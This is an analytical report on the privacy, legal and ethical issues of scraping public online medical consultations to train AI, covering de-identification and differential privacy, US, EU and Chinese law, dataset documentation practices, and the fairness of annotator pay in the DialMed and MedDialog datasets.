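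A language model can reword the unusual phrases in a document until a search no longer leads to the original. *Protecting De-identified Documents from Search-based Linkage Attacks* presents this defence but acknowledges that an attacker with the full set of originals might still find a match. Rewording also loses the patient's own wording. A chatbot has to understand patients who describe their symptoms vaguely or in the wrong order, and it will learn less about how to do so from tidied text.

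*MediTOD* (Saley, Saha et al., 2024) avoids real patients by using interviews in which medical professionals played both the doctor and the patient. This exposes no patient's illness, but the dataset has only 213 conversations from two specialties, and they follow the format of a medical school exam, which is more orderly than a real consultation.

A language model can produce synthetic conversations much more cheaply, but if it learned from real ones, it may repeat them. In the comparison by Xin and colleagues, 48% of the information was still recoverable.

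**Differential privacy** is the only defence here with a mathematical guarantee. If two sets of training data differ in one record, the probability of any outcome of training on one set is at most e^ε times its probability on the other, plus a very small allowance. The number ε is the privacy budget, and a smaller budget gives more protection. The factor e^ε is about 2.7 when ε = 1 and about 1,100 when ε = 7, so the formal guarantee at 7 is weak even if the practical protection is better.

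In the exam-question test, even an extremely loose privacy budget of 1,024 produced descriptions that were slightly worse than none. Bhujel calls the loss in performance modest when training a model on MedDialog with budgets from 1 to 7, and three language models rated the private version's answers higher overall. But that version had received an extra stage of training that the ordinary one had not. On a test of biomedical questions, ordinary training raised accuracy from 55% to 64%, while private training brought no gain. The private versions scored between 53% and 55% and answered "yes" to most questions.

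The guarantee also covers only the trained model. If the team publishes the conversations as well, anyone can read them there.

**Controlled access** means keeping the conversations on a secure system and admitting researchers who accept conditions, as NHS England did with the records behind Foresight. The text keeps its medical detail, so accuracy doesn't suffer, but the arrangement takes up researchers' time and makes results harder to check. Jiang and colleagues, for example, released their code but withheld the hospital notes, even in masked form. Access agreements also often forbid researchers to send text to outside companies, which rules out many of the strongest language models, as *A local language model layered with rule-based and neural detectors* points out.

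Controlled access still suits consultation data better than the other defences, because the medical details that make a conversation useful are often the ones that identify the patient. While the original pages remain public, anyone can read them one at a time, so controlled access mainly stops people from searching thousands of conversations at once. Consultation websites would have to help by limiting bulk downloads, as Lermen and colleagues suggest. Researchers also have to restrict access before they publish the data, because nobody can recall copies that people have already downloaded.

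## What does the law require of researchers who scrape consultations?

Suppose a university team copies 10,000 public consultations, trains a model on them to recommend drugs, and publishes the model and the conversations online. The team removes the usernames but asks nobody for permission. Whether this is legal depends largely on where the team works. A German university that scraped Chunyu would have to follow EU law even though the patients are in China, while a Chinese university would normally have to follow only Chinese law. The law may let a team copy the conversations and train a model on them but not publish them.

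### United States

The Common Rule, a set of regulations shared by many federal agencies, requires ethics review and consent for much research on people. It covers research that those agencies support, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Updated Common Rule*, so it does not apply to a company that pays for its own work. When the agencies revised the rule, they chose not to extend it even to clinical trials without federal funding, according to the Federal Register's *Federal Policy for the Protection of Human Subjects* (2017). Many universities apply it to all their research anyway.

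According to UNC's guide *Final (Revised) Common Rule*, research involves a human subject if the researchers interact with a living person, or obtain or use "identifiable private information" about one. Information is private if the person gave it for a specific purpose and can reasonably expect it not to become public, as with a medical record. It is identifiable if the researcher can readily work out who the person is. A consultation on an open page is usually not private in this sense, and one without a name is often not identifiable. A review board can then conclude that the team is not doing human subjects research, as RedHOT's board did.

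A patient who types a question to a named doctor may reasonably expect privacy if the site does not make clear that strangers can read the question. A review board that checks only whether the page opens without a password has not considered what the patient expected.

The meaning of "readily" may also be changing. The University of Arkansas for Medical Sciences (UAMS) says boards struggle with the idea of identifiability. The rule requires the agencies to re-examine the term at least every four years, and UAMS quotes their aim of keeping up with "the evolving understanding of the concept". More text may count as identifiable now that a language model can trace some people from their posts for a few dollars.

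The Common Rule exempts secondary research on publicly available consultations, even if they are identifiable private information, but it does not define "publicly available". The old rule also required the data to exist already when researchers applied for review. *FAQs from Applicants*, an archived page from the National Institutes of Health, describes such data as "on the shelf". The revised rule dropped that requirement, so a team can now claim the exemption for posts that patients have not written yet.

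Another exemption covers information that researchers record without identifiers, but only if they do not contact the people it describes. A team that messages patients to let them opt out, as RedHOT's did, cannot use this exemption and has to rely on the one for publicly available information. A team that is unsure whether its data count as public therefore has a reason not to tell the patients.

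Marshall University's *Guide For Coded Private Information or Biological Specimens* explains that if no exemption applies, the project needs a board's review and the patients' consent, unless the board waives consent. A board can waive it if, among other conditions, the risk is minimal and the research could not practicably go ahead without the waiver.

A finding of "not human subjects research" means only that the Common Rule does not require review or consent. The review board has not approved the project as ethical, and it may not have considered what happens once strangers can download the data. The finding also does not cover copyright, the website's terms or the laws of other countries.

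Under the Common Rule, a board should not count the long-range effects of applying the research findings, even in a full review. It could therefore consider whether the dataset exposes patients, but not whether a drug recommender built from it might later injure other people, which is one of the main concerns about medical AI.

HIPAA, the main American law on the privacy of medical records, usually does not apply either. It binds health insurers, the clearinghouses that process claims, care providers who bill electronically, and contractors who handle patients' data for any of these. It does not bind a forum such as r/AskDocs or a university team that copies its pages. HIPAA may cover a telemedicine company that bills insurers. If such a company published its patients' questions without authorization, it could be breaking the law, but the company would be liable for that, not a stranger who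 copied the page.

Researchers often use HIPAA's list of 18 kinds of identifier, such as names, telephone numbers and exact dates, as a checklist for removing identifying details from data. HIPAA does not require this of teams outside the care system, and the list does not include the patient's illness.

### European Union

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) protects information about identifiable living people even if it is already public. Health data belong to a special category that nobody may use unless one of ten exceptions applies. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interprets this category broadly and ruled in 2024 that it includes orders for non-prescription medicines from an online pharmacy.

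The team needs one of these exceptions as well as an ordinary legal basis for using personal data. It can't claim that patients consented by posting. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, says in its draft *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026) that people who put their data on an open page have not agreed to scraping, even if the site has no file telling programs to keep out.

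A private company usually relies on "legitimate interest" as its legal basis. The EDPB's *Guidelines 1/2024* (2026), which became final in November, set three conditions: the interest must be lawful, clearly stated and real; there must be no less intrusive method that works as well; and the interests of the people concerned must not outweigh that interest. Public authorities cannot use this basis for their official tasks, so a public university normally relies on its legal duty to do research. The scraping guidelines cover only private bodies, but a public university still needs an exception to use health data.

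The most obvious candidate is the exception for data that the person has "manifestly made public". The Court of Justice set a high standard for this exception in 2023, in a case between Meta and the German competition authority. The person must have intended, by a clear and deliberate act, to show the data to the general public. If a site has privacy settings, it matters whether the person knowingly chose to let anyone see the data.

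Most patients on Haodf made no such choice, because consultations were public by default and the doctor decided whether to hide them. The exception also applies only to people who publish their own data, so it cannot cover the child with the groin swelling, whose parent wrote the post.

The 2023 ruling did not deal with people who post anonymously and are later identified. A woman who asks about HIV without giving her name has made an account of the illness public, but arguably not the fact that *she* has it. If someone later identifies her, they learn something she never chose to publish.

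Companies that crawl the whole web have a different argument. In *GC and Others* (2019), the Court of Justice held that the ban on using sensitive data applies to a search engine only within its "responsibilities, powers and capabilities". The EDPB thinks this reasoning can extend to AI training, but only if the developer collects sensitive data by accident, cannot easily tell in advance that they are there, and takes steps to filter, delete and block them.

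A team that scrapes a medical website on purpose fails the test. The operator of a general crawler that picks up a few consultations by accident may therefore be in a stronger legal position than a medical team that wants them to help patients. The rule makes sense as a way to discourage people from collecting sensitive data, but it applies no matter how good their reasons are.

The exception for scientific research is the team's best option. It does not require consent, but it must rest on an EU or national law with safeguards for patients, so what it allows varies by country. Germany's Federal Data Protection Act allows research on health data if the research requires it and the researchers' interests substantially outweigh the patients'. But the same section forbids researchers to publish personal data without consent, unless publication is indispensable for presenting findings about contemporary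 history. A German team might therefore be allowed to train its model on the conversations but not to put them online without consent.

Who counts as a researcher is not always clear. Wyber (2026) points out in *What Counts as Scientific Research?* that no EU law defines scientific research in its binding provisions. According to Inside Privacy's *New EDPB Guidelines on the Use of Personal Data in Scientific Research* (2026), the regulators' draft guidance covers both commercial and academic research but does not address other laws specific to health data. A proposed amendment to the GDPR would add a definition. Science Europe, an association of research organisations, argues in its *Position Statement Digital Omnibus* that the definition should depend on a project's methods, not its expected contribution to innovation. Under such a definition, a company could not classify product development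 as research merely because the product might be useful.

### Informing patients, and when data are anonymous

EU law also requires the team to tell people that it has their data, unless this is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. The EDPB considers the number of people, the age of the data and the safeguards the team has adopted. In one of its examples, a developer that collects forum posts going back 20 years, without direct identifiers, does not have to write to everyone. In another, a developer that collects recent posts from 5,000 people, and has their names and email addresses, must inform each of them.

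The imagined team falls between these examples. Ten thousand patients are few enough to notify, but the team has no addresses and would need the website's help. If it cannot reach them, it must at least publish a notice that gives its legal basis, its sources and the patients' rights. The EDPB considers it good practice to include a searchable list of the scraped pages. For consultations this could do harm, because the list would lead readers to the original posts.

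These duties do not apply to anonymous data. Under the GDPR, data are anonymous if nobody can identify the person by any means they are reasonably likely to use. In September 2025 the Court of Justice ruled that pseudonymised data are not always personal data for a recipient who cannot identify the people they describe. The EDPB's draft guidelines on anonymisation take a similar approach. *It's all 'relative'* (Chatzitheodorou, 2026) explains that the same data may therefore be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another.

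*EDPB web scraping guidelines for generative AI* (2026), a summary by the privacy software company Secure Privacy, describes a three-part draft test for anonymity. Data pass if nobody can isolate one person's record, link it to other data or infer facts about the person. If the data fail any part, the team has to analyse the risk of re-identification more closely before calling them anonymous.

This approach helps a team that keeps the text on a secure system and gives access only to researchers who have no way of identifying the patients. It helps much less if the team offers the text as an open download, because some of the people who download it could know enough to recognise a patient.

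### What the EU may change

In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments that included a narrower definition of personal data. The part that postponed deadlines under the EU's AI Act has been in force since July 2026, but the changes to the GDPR are not law.

The Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position on those changes on 21 October 2026. It kept the present definition of personal data, White reports in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*. But it would add a rule that pseudonymised data are not personal for a third party who cannot identify the people, according to Cornelißen (2026) in *Daten-Omnibus*. If that party passed the data to someone who could identify them, the GDPR would apply again.

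A new article would also confirm that developers may use legitimate interest as the legal basis for training AI on personal data. In *AI* (2026), the campaign group noyb calls this "digital expropriation" and argues that companies' interests would automatically prevail. Cornelißen thinks developers would still have to weigh their interests against those of the people concerned, because the legal basis the article refers to includes that test.

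The outcome of that dispute would make little difference to researchers who scrape medical consultations. The Council's text would allow health data in a training set only if they got there by accident. Developers would have to delete any they found or, if that was technically impossible, keep them out of the model's output and away from third parties. A team that collected consultations deliberately would still need another exception.

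Parliament expects to agree its own position in February 2027, and negotiations will follow (Rudl, *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz*, 2026). The scraping guidelines may change too, and the law firm Reed Smith does not expect a final version before the end of 2026 (*EDPB web scraping guidelines for AI*, 2026).

### China

China's Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021. The DialMed team may have copied the conversations before then, but anyone who repeated the project today would have to comply with the law.

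The law is more permissive than the GDPR in one respect. Its Articles 13 and 27 allow an organisation to use personal information without consent, within a reasonable scope, if the person made it public or someone else lawfully did. The person can refuse this use, and the organisation needs consent if the use would have a major effect on the person's rights and interests.

However, Article 28 classifies medical information as sensitive, along with all information about children under 14. An organisation may use sensitive information only for a specific purpose, when the use is sufficiently necessary, and under strict protection. Article 29 also requires separate consent, which means consent to that particular use rather than to a long list of general terms.

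The law does not specify which rule prevails when sensitive information is already public. A researcher could argue that Article 29 matters only when consent is the legal basis, and that public information has its own legal basis. A patient could reply that lawmakers wrote a special rule for sensitive information because ordinary permissions were not enough. The patient's reading is safer for a team to follow, because exposing someone's illness could easily have a major effect on them, in which case Article 27 would require consent anyway.

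"Reasonable scope" is also uncertain. Before the law took effect, Chinese courts ruled differently in two cases about companies that republished court judgments naming people. In 2019 a Suzhou court ruled against a company that kept a judgment online after a person it named objected. In 2021 a Beijing court ruled for the company in the other case.

Releasing the conversations is harder to justify than training on them. Article 25 requires organisations to get separate consent before publishing personal information they handle, and the law has no general exception for research. If foreign researchers can download the data, the team may also have to follow the rules on sending personal information abroad.

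The law does not apply to anonymised text, but text counts as anonymised only if nobody can identify the person or reverse the process. Text that could identify someone when combined with other information is only de-identified, and the law still applies to it. Removing usernames probably does not anonymise a conversation that anyone can find by searching for a sentence from it.

In February 2023 four Chinese government bodies issued rules on the ethics review of life science and medical research involving people. The rules cover universities as well as hospitals, including research on health information. Article 32 allows an exemption for research that uses lawfully obtained public data or anonymised data, provided the research does not physically injure anyone or involve sensitive personal information or commercial interests.

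Public consultations contain medical information, so the exemption covers them only if the team has anonymised them. It is therefore much narrower than the American exemption, which has no such condition. The rules came out a year after the DialMed paper, so they are not evidence that the team did anything wrong, but they weaken the argument that research on medical conversations needs no review when the conversations are public.

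China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies that offer a service to the public to train it on lawfully obtained data and to have consent for personal information where the law requires it. The rules exempt researchers who do not offer their system to the public, but China's personal information law still applies to them.

### Contract and copyright

A website may be able to sue a team for breaking its terms, but only if the team agreed to them. In 2022 an American appeals court found that hiQ, a company that scraped public LinkedIn profiles, had probably not broken the federal law against computer hacking. Later that year a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement. In 2024 another court held that Meta's terms did not stop a company from scraping public pages while logged out. A team that registers for an account and accepts the terms therefore takes a greater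 legal risk than one that copies pages anyone can open.

The patient and doctor who write a consultation usually own the copyright at first, though a site's terms may also give the site broad rights. In June 2025 two federal judges in California held that training language models on books was fair use in the cases before them. Neither ruling permits researchers to distribute copies, as they do when they release a dataset. Chinese law similarly lets researchers copy small amounts of published work for their research but not publish the copies.

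EU copyright law lets universities copy works for text and data mining if they have lawful access, even if a website's terms forbid it. Companies may do the same unless the rights holder has objected. But a ban on scraping still matters under data protection law. The European Data Protection Board thinks that users of a site that blocks scrapers and forbids AI training cannot reasonably expect a company to use their posts to train AI. The ban could therefore help a patient's privacy complaint even if it didn't help the website in a copyright dispute.

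Patients are unlikely to enforce their copyright, because a patient who sued over an anonymous post about an embarrassing illness would have to come forward as its author.

### Where the law and ethics differ

An American team could probably legally publish the parent's questions about the child's swelling without telling the family. But the legality of publishing them does not resolve the family's complaint that they never agreed to a permanent, public copy.

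The law can also block research that is easier to defend. Suppose a European team wants to find out whether a website's doctors give dangerous advice, and keeps the conversations on a secure system. If no national research law applies, the team may have no legal way to use the conversations, even though the study could protect patients and expose nobody. Analysing the text by hand would not necessarily help, because the GDPR also covers organised records compiled by hand.

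| | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copying and training | Usually permitted, because the Common Rule exempts public data and HIPAA rarely applies | Requires a legal basis and an exception for health data, most likely under a national research law | May be possible without consent within a reasonable scope, but sensitive information may require separate consent |
| Releasing the conversations | No general privacy ban, but copyright and contract claims are possible | Depends on national law unless the text is anonymous for everyone who can get it; Germany generally requires consent | Requires separate consent or strict anonymisation |
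| Telling patients | Not generally required | Required individually, or by public notice if individual contact is impossible or disproportionate | Generally required, with extra information for sensitive data |
| Ethics review | Not required if there is no human subject; institutions decide how to confirm exemptions | Depends on national law and the institution | Required unless an exemption applies, which is unlikely for consultations that are not anonymous |
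| Left open | When a language model makes a person "readily" identifiable | Whether an anonymous patient has "manifestly" published their own health data | Which rule prevails when sensitive information is already public |
| Where law and ethics differ | A release can be lawful although patients never hear of it and cannot refuse | Accidental collection can be easier to defend in law than deliberate research that would help patients | Patients have a right to refuse, but it is useless to those who never learn that a team has their words |

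## What should a paper disclose about its data and its annotators' pay?

Reviewers and readers can't object to what researchers leave out of a paper, just as patients can't object to a team having their words if they never learn of it. In the DialMed ethics statement, He and colleagues cover collection, privacy and pay in three sentences, though several norms call for much more.

### Datasheets, checklists and reporting guidelines

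In *Datasheets for Datasets* (2021), Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues proposed that datasets come with documentation like the datasheets that tell engineers how an electronic component behaves and when it will fail. The makers of a dataset would explain why they built it, what it contains, how they collected, cleaned and labelled the data, what people should use it for, and who will maintain it. If the data are about people, the makers would also say whether they notified those people and got their consent, how someone can withdraw consent, and whether anyone could identify a person by combining the data with other sources. They would also disclose who collected the data and how much those people were paid. Gebru and colleagues advise against automating the answers, and they want makers to read the questions before collecting any data, while they can still change their plans.

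Computational linguists have had a compulsory checklist for submitting papers since 2022. NAACL 2022's *New checklist for Responsible NLP Research* announced it, and ACL Rolling Review, which handles reviews for the field's main conferences, publishes the full text. Under the checklist, a team that scrapes a website should give the site's terms of service and, if it uses the data without consent, argue that it has a legal basis for doing so. It should also explain how it looked for names and other identifiers. If readers could still find the speakers by searching for their words, the team should discuss the harm that might do.

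The team should disclose what it paid annotators for each task, how it estimated the time a task would take, and why the wage is fair for people in the annotators' situation. It should also address consent and approval by an ethics review board.

Authors may answer "no" to any of these questions if they give a reason, and a "no" is not grounds for rejection. The checklist therefore mainly requires disclosure, so a team that never went to a review board complies if it explains why.

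The checklist was new when the DialMed paper came out, so the team did not clearly break it. But ACL 2021's *Ethics Review Questions* already had reviewers of new datasets consider how the authors had respected participants' privacy and whether annotators had received fair pay.

Medical journals have their own guidelines, which differ by type of study. TRIPOD+AI (2024) is for models that predict a diagnosis or outcome, TRIPOD-LLM (2025) is for language models in health care, CHART (2025) is for studies of chatbots that give health advice, and CONSORT-AI (2020) is for randomized trials. These guidelines are mostly about whether a reader can trust the results, and they include little about pay. Researchers following CONSORT-AI, for example, should describe any analysis of the system's errors, and those following TRIPOD-LLM should describe the annotators' background and how well the annotators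 agreed. A team working with medical conversations would need a medical guideline for harmful errors and the linguists' checklist for the source website and the annotators.

### What the law requires companies to publish

Since August 2025, the EU's AI Act has required companies that release general-purpose AI models to publish a summary of the content they trained them on. Under the European Commission's template, they must name the largest public datasets they used and the web domains that supplied the most scraped text. A patient could learn from the summary that a company had scraped a consultation website, if the site was large enough to be listed, but not whether the company had copied her own conversation. The duty would not apply to DialMed's model, which is not general-purpose because it only recommends drugs, and the Act also exempts models developed solely for research.

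Since January 2026, California's Assembly Bill 2013 has required developers who offer generative AI to the public there to post a summary of their training data, including its sources, when it was collected and whether it contains personal information. However, the bill takes its definition of personal information from the state's privacy law, which excludes much of what people have made public themselves. A developer could argue that a consultation on an open page is not personal information, and report that its data contains none. This would be harder to argue if a parent wrote the post about their child.

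Neither law requires companies to disclose what their annotators earned.

### How well do researchers comply?

From 2015 to 2020, 703 papers at three leading language-technology conferences used crowd workers, who do small tasks online for strangers. Only 122 of these papers (17%) mentioned payment, and 14 mentioned ethics review. The share that mentioned payment rose from 7% in 2015 to 23% in 2020.

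*Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent audit of what papers disclose about annotation. It used a language model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers published from 2018 to 2025. The papers often reported how the team recruited annotators, what expertise the annotators had and how much they labelled. They often left out pay, training and how far annotators agreed, especially when the annotators were judging a model's output. Reporting improved over the period, but unevenly.

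It can be hard to tell what a paper has disclosed. When team members read the same papers separately, their chance-corrected agreement was only 0.585. The language model's agreement with the team's final answers was 0.606, so the audit is about as reliable as a careful human reading and could be wrong about any single paper.

People who document datasets tend to describe the files but write little about the risks of using them. Yang, Liang and Zou (2024), in *Navigating Dataset Documentations in AI*, examined 7,433 dataset cards on Hugging Face. Among the 100 most downloaded datasets, 86% had a card with every recommended section filled in, compared with 7.9% of datasets with no downloads. Even in the cards for popular datasets, the section on considerations for using the data, which covers social impact and bias, made up about 2% of the text.

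Medical researchers have a mixed record too. *Randomized Clinical Trials of Machine Learning Interventions in Health Care* (Plana, Shung and colleagues, 2022) reviewed 41 trials. None met every item in the CONSORT-AI reporting guideline, and 38 had no analysis of the system's errors, which readers most need to judge harm. Many of those trials began before the guideline existed. Martindale and colleagues (2024) later reviewed 65 trials and found that the typical one met 90% of the items, though only 10 mentioned using the guideline.

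Companies disclose less. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues gave 13 AI developers an average of 41 points out of 100, and training data was among the weakest areas. They published the index before the EU could fine developers for failing to publish a summary of their training data, so its scores are a baseline for later judging whether the law works.

### The blank fields on MedDialog's card

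Nine fields on MedDialog's Hugging Face card contain only the words "More Information Needed". They include the fields for personal and sensitive information, the people who wrote the text, the dataset's social impact, its biases and its other limitations.

According to the card, a volunteer added the dataset to the site, so the researchers who built MedDialog may never have seen the blank fields. The volunteer included the source websites' bans on scraping, which many dataset makers would have left out. But a volunteer cannot know whether the original team told the patients or which details it removed. This is a weakness of any system that lets one group build a dataset and another document it.

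Some of the completed fields are also unreliable. The summary lists 1.1 million Chinese conversations, but the file listing shows 1.9 million in the raw version and 3.4 million in the processed one. The summary lists 260,000 English conversations, but the processed English version has 603.

A useful entry for personal and sensitive information could be a short warning that the conversations describe people's illnesses and treatment, that some are about children, and that the raw files link to the original pages. It would add that the card has no record of whether anyone asked the patients, or of which personal details the makers removed. Even "unknown" would be better than a blank, because it would show that somebody had considered the question. For the two annotation fields, the correct entry is "none", since MedDialog has no labels. While they are blank, a reader can't tell whether they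 don't apply or nobody thought about them.

### What a full DialMed disclosure would contain

He and colleagues disclose more than the MedDialog card does, but some of it is in appendices, and several entries are missing altogether.

| Entry | What the DialMed paper discloses | What a full entry would add |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The website Chunyu | When patients wrote the conversations, when the team copied them, and how many it discarded |
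| Permission | Nothing | Chunyu's terms at the time, the legal basis for copying, and the terms for reusing the dataset |
| Patients | Nothing about notice or consent | Whether anyone told them, and how to have a conversation removed |
| Personal details | The team processed details such as usernames | Every type of detail it removed, how it checked, what it missed in a sample, and whether a web search finds the original page |
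| Ethics review | Nothing | A board's decision, or the reason for not going to one |
| Annotators | Three people with medical backgrounds | Their qualifications, location and instructions, and how the team recruited them |
| Pay | 1 yuan per label | What counts as a label, the typical time per conversation, the hourly wage, and pay for repeated or discarded work |
| Coverage | 16 diseases and 70 drugs, with one disease marked per conversation | Which patients the data leave out or describe badly |
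| Harmful errors | Possible "bad cases", types of mismatch, and rates of drug interaction | A doctor's judgement of which wrong recommendations could injure someone |
| Use | Assistance for doctors | Uses the team advises against, such as advising patients directly |

The entry on coverage matters for safety. The annotators marked only the disease behind each patient's main complaint, even if the patient had others. A developer who did not read the appendix could easily assume that the patients had no other illnesses, and other illnesses often determine which drugs are safe.

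The appendix also contains the paper's most specific evidence of danger. He and colleagues used a Chinese drug database to check how often the recommended drugs interact with each other. Among pairs of drugs recommended together, 1.12% of the doctors' pairs and 1.90% of the model's were known to interact. The team considered both rates low and saw no need to control them at that stage. That may be reasonable, since many interactions are minor and doctors sometimes accept them. But the model's rate was about 70% higher than the doctors', and the ethics statement, which says that bad cases are possible, does not mention this result.

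Most of the missing entries would take a few sentences each. The check for personal details is the hardest, because someone would have to read a sample of conversations and search for phrases from them online. If the team had found the original pages easily that way, it would have had a reason not to release the text.

### What is one yuan per label worth?

Nobody can judge whether one yuan per label is low pay without knowing how long a label took. An annotator who needs 30 seconds per label earns 120 yuan an hour, while one who needs five minutes earns 12.

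Most of the DialMed team worked at Zhejiang University in Hangzhou, so that city's minimum wage is a natural first comparison. According to the Hangzhou Municipal Government's *Gazette of the People's Government of Hangzhou Municipality* (2021), the minimum for part-time work rose to 22 yuan an hour on 1 August 2021. The province did not raise its minimum wages again until January 2024, Xinhua (2024) reported, so the same rate applied in 2022. The pay was above the minimum if a label took less than 60/22 minutes, or about 2 minutes and 44 seconds.

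This assumes that the annotators lived in Hangzhou and did the work after July 2021, but the paper gives neither their location nor the dates. Elsewhere in the province, the minimum could be as low as 18 yuan, according to China Daily's *Zhejiang raises minimum wage* (2021). At that wage, the break-even time would rise to 3.3 minutes.

A bigger problem is that "label" could mean two things. If each conversation counts as one label, paying two annotators to read all 11,996 conversations would have cost 23,992 yuan (about $3,800). But the annotators marked a disease and an average of 1.88 drugs in each conversation. If each of those counts as a label, the cost would have been about 69,000 yuan ($11,000).

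Readers can roughly guess the wage from the length of the conversations. The conversations average about 11 turns of about 18 characters each, if the team measured length in characters, so an adult could read one in less than a minute. The annotators had more to read than this, because the team later deleted everything after the recommendation. They also had to find and mark the disease and the drugs.

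| Time per conversation | Hourly wage if a label is a conversation | Hourly wage if the disease and each drug are separate labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 60 yuan | 173 yuan |
| 2 minutes | 30 yuan | 86 yuan |
| 4 minutes | 15 yuan | 43 yuan |

The pay was probably above the minimum wage, since four minutes seems long for such short texts. But the estimate varies almost threefold depending on the unit alone, and the paper could have specified which one it meant in one more sentence.

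These sums may leave out some of the work. A third annotator settled disagreements, and the team did two more rounds of annotation after new drugs turned up and some recommendations proved ambiguous. If both annotators reannotated every conversation in both rounds, the totals would triple. The team also discarded conversations in which the drugs did not suit the patient. If annotators earned nothing for those, their real wage was lower than the table suggests.

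The DialMed paper presents the payment as a way to ensure the dataset's quality. Paying by the label is an odd way to do that because it rewards speed. If annotators earned a separate yuan for each drug, they also had a small reason to mark doubtful ones. In *Financial Incentives and the "Performance of Crowds"* (2009), Mason and Watts found that higher pay led online workers to do more tasks but not to do them better. The high agreement between DialMed's annotators is much better evidence of quality than the payment.

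### How other teams describe pay

An hourly figure is more useful. Saley and colleagues, who made the MediTOD dataset from acted interviews, report that each annotator earned $8 an hour, more than the average data annotator in their country. The team hired six people with training in medicine or pharmacy through a professional service, and told them beforehand that it would publish the work.

Mohamed and colleagues paid the physicians who checked MedRoundsQA $5 an hour. They say, without citing a source, that this is well above what resident physicians typically earn in Egypt. They recruited the physicians through their own academic and clinical networks, which helps find qualified people but can make it awkward for a junior doctor to refuse.

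Lan, Ming and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Reliable and Empathetic Depression-Diagnosis-Oriented Chats*, describe annotators' pay only as "fair and reasonable compensation", which readers cannot check. Unlike the other teams, they also report that they stayed in touch with annotators to prevent psychological harm from reading so many distressing conversations.

Lan et al.'s disclosure is the hardest of these to criticize because it contains no number. He et al. give a figure, which lets readers make an awkward calculation. Authors will learn to be vague if reviewers question low numbers but accept vague assurances.

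### What would fair pay be?

The table converts several possible pay standards into yuan, then into the longest time a one-yuan label could take and still meet each standard. It uses an assumed 174 paid hours a month for the monthly and annual figures, and the DialMed paper's exchange rate for the dollar figures.

| Standard | Yuan per hour | Longest time per label |
|---|---|---|
| Hangzhou minimum wage for part-time work, 2021 | 22 | 2.7 minutes |
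| Hangzhou living wage, 2024 | 28 | 2.2 minutes |
| Same rate as MedRoundsQA ($5) | 31 | 1.9 minutes |
| Same rate as MediTOD ($8) | 50 | 1.2 minutes |
| Average pay in eastern China, 2021 | 59 | 1.0 minute |

**The minimum wage** is easy to look up, and paying less is usually illegal. But governments set it for all jobs, including those that need no training, whereas DialMed's annotators had medical backgrounds. It can also be ambiguous within a single city. Hangzhou's monthly minimum for full-time workers was 2,280 yuan, or about 13 yuan an hour, much less than the rate for part-time work. ACL Rolling Review's *Guidelines for Ethics Reviewing* also tells reviewers not to rely on national laws, since authors come from many countries. Paying the local minimum therefore might not satisfy reviewers.

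**A living wage** is enough for a decent standard of living, including food, housing, health care and something for emergencies. The Global Living Wage Coalition's *Living Wage for Hangzhou, China* (2024) puts it at 4,824 yuan a month, about twice the city's monthly minimum wage at the time. The estimate assumes a family of 3.5 people that has 1.74 workers and basic costs of 7,515 yuan a month. A single worker covering all of those costs would need to earn at least 43 yuan an hour.

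Another objection is that the living-wage standard was designed for full-time jobs. A medical student who labels conversations for two evenings does not need to support a family on that pay. And an annotator who depends on such work but gets only ten hours a week will not earn enough to live on, even at a living wage.

**The going professional rate** is what the annotators could earn elsewhere with the same skills. Mohamed and colleagues use this standard, which takes the annotators' training into account, but it is hard to choose the right comparison. Saley and colleagues compare their annotators' pay with that of other data annotators, though they hired them for their medical knowledge, and the pay might look less generous next to a pharmacist's. The "medical background" of DialMed's annotators could mean a nursing student or a senior doctor. Average pay is a crude substitute. The National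 Bureau of Statistics of China's *The Average Annual Wage of Persons Employed in Urban Non-private Units* (2022) gives 124,019 yuan a year for the eastern region, but this figure covers every occupation and leaves out private firms.

The going rate also reflects any unfairness in the local market. If a country's hospitals badly underpay junior doctors, a research team can exceed the going rate and still pay very little.

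Equal pay across countries avoids this problem. A corrected medical record is worth the same to the dataset's users whether the doctor who corrected it lives in Cairo or Chicago. The usual objection is that living costs differ, so the same pay in dollars buys more in some countries than in others. Teams might also stop hiring in poorer countries if every annotator cost the same. In medicine, high pay for AI work could also draw doctors away from patients in places with too few doctors.

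These objections are good reasons not to insist on identical pay, but they don't justify giving the whole saving to the research team or its funder. The most defensible standard is probably the local rate for the annotators' actual qualifications, with a living wage as the minimum. It would give skilled people a reason to do the work and protect those whose profession is badly paid. A team that uses this standard should publish the pay comparison it relied on, so that others can dispute it.

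### What people earn for AI work

Actual pay varies widely. *A Data-Driven Analysis of Workers' Earnings on Amazon Mechanical Turk* (Hara, Adams and colleagues, 2018) recorded the work of 2,676 people on Amazon's crowd-work site. The median worker earned about $2 an hour, and only 4% earned more than the US federal minimum of $7.25. Pay was this low partly because people spent unpaid time looking for tasks and working on tasks that they gave up or that the customer rejected. A researcher who times only the completed tasks will overestimate what the workers earned per hour.

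More recent evidence suggests better, though not comfortable, pay for American workers. The Alphabet Workers Union and the campaign group TechEquity surveyed 160 data workers in the United States for *Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* (2025). Median pay was $15 an hour and the median week was 29 hours, which comes to less than $23,000 a year. The respondents were not a random sample, and a union has an interest in showing low pay.

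Specialists can earn far more. Mercor, a company that recruits experts to train and test AI models, said in October 2025 that its contractors earned more than $85 an hour on average. That average includes lawyers, bankers and engineers as well as doctors, and Mercor wants to attract recruits. Still, the average is 17 times what the physicians who checked MedRoundsQA received. If Mohamed and colleagues are right about local earnings, a resident in Egypt paid at that rate would make more in an hour than in two days at the hospital.

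Academics value their own time quite differently from their annotators'. Kunilovskaya and colleagues, whose annotators ranged from master's students to professors, valued the work of annotating 41 papers at about €6,300. That is more than DialMed's two annotators would have received together for reading all 11,996 conversations, if each conversation counted as one label. The tasks were very different, since each paper was about 17 pages long and annotators had to fill in 26 categories, but the comparison gives some idea of how little a team can pay to have medical data labelled.

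### Does disclosure change what researchers do?

Disclosure could improve conduct in two ways. Researchers might notice a problem while writing their disclosures, or they might behave better because they expect others to read them.

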